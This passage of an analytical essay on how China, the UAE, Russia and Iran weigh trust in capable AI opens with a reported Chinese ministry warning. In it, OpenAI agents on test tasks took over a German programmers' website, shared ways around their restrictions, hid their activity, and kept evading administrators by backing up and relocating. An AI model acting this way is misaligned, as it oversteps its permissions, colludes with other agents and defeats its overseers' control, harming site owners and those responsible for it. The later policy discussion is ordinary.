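A few days later his ministry did warn about AI that misbehaves on its own. It described how a group of OpenAI's agents, while working on test tasks in May and June, had taken over a German programmers' website and posted more than 10,000 messages there. The agents shared answers and ways to get around their restrictions and hide what they were doing. When the site's administrators began deleting pages, the agents made backups and directed one another to new addresses, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026).

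This is the closest Chinese officials have come in public to expressing a fear of disloyal machines. The ministry was particularly worried that agents with limited abilities could become much more effective by working together, because one agent's trick soon became available to all. If that is right, choosing weaker agents would offer only partial protection. The ministry recommended authorising agents carefully, setting strict limits on their permissions and data, and stopping them at once if they exceeded their authority.

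The ministry also had a political reason to publicise an American company's failure, and it criticised the companies involved for not disclosing the incident promptly. Still, its advice is practical and would apply equally to a Chinese agent. The advice also conflicts somewhat with the May guidelines, in which three other government bodies promoted research on cooperation between agents, so Chinese agencies evidently do not all weigh the risks the same way.

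Military AI raises the question of human control most sharply. Chen wrote that algorithms increasingly determine how accurate and effective strikes are, which is a reason to want good algorithms. But in November 2024 Xi and the US president, Joe Biden, had agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment limits AI's autonomy in only one decision, so an army can still use capable AI to find targets or plan supplies. Biden, an elected president, made the same commitment, so it does not depend on a dictator's fear of his generals, although Xi has recently purged several of his own.

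In March 2025, Thome found no evidence that the Chinese state was using DeepSeek for repression or military purposes, but thought it highly likely that the state would do so, given Xi's policy of combining civilian and military technology. Local governments had advertised their chatbots because they wanted credit for them. Security agencies have more reason to keep quiet, so newspapers are least likely to report the deployments that would best show how far China's leaders trust capable AI.

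### The Gulf, Russia and Iran

The United Arab Emirates has made almost the opposite choice from China about foreign ownership. It plans to run half of its government on AI agents, and the plan relies on a data centre that American companies will operate. If the plan works, the country's rulers will have accepted AI that is capable, highly autonomous and dependent on foreign suppliers.

The Emirates could lose access to American models, as Anthropic's users did after the US government's order in June 2026. A small state may accept this risk because it has few alternatives, while China has several companies that can build leading models. The two policies may therefore differ more because of the size of each country's AI industry than because of how much its rulers trust machines.

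The Emirates' target is also an announcement, and it does not specify what the agents will be allowed to decide. An office could count a service as automated even if an official still approves every file an agent prepares. Measuring how much control the rulers have given up would require seeing the agents' permissions, especially in the police and armed forces.

Russia has put more weight on domestic ownership, even though its own language models may be inferior. Sanctions make it hard to say whether this is a choice. Even if the Kremlin wanted an American model for its ministries, the supplier or the US government could refuse. Russian companies also cannot freely buy the chips they would need to catch up.

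Russia has been more willing to use effective AI in surveillance. Moscow's Sfera system monitors millions of metro passengers, but it only recognises faces, and officers make the arrests. The Kremlin can therefore benefit from accurate recognition without trusting a machine's political judgement.

The cameras Iran uses to enforce its dress code also perform a narrow task, and more intelligent ones would not have made the police more willing to enforce it. Sanctions restrict Iran's access to advanced chips, as they do Russia's, so its reliance on narrow systems is weak evidence of whether its leaders would fear better ones.
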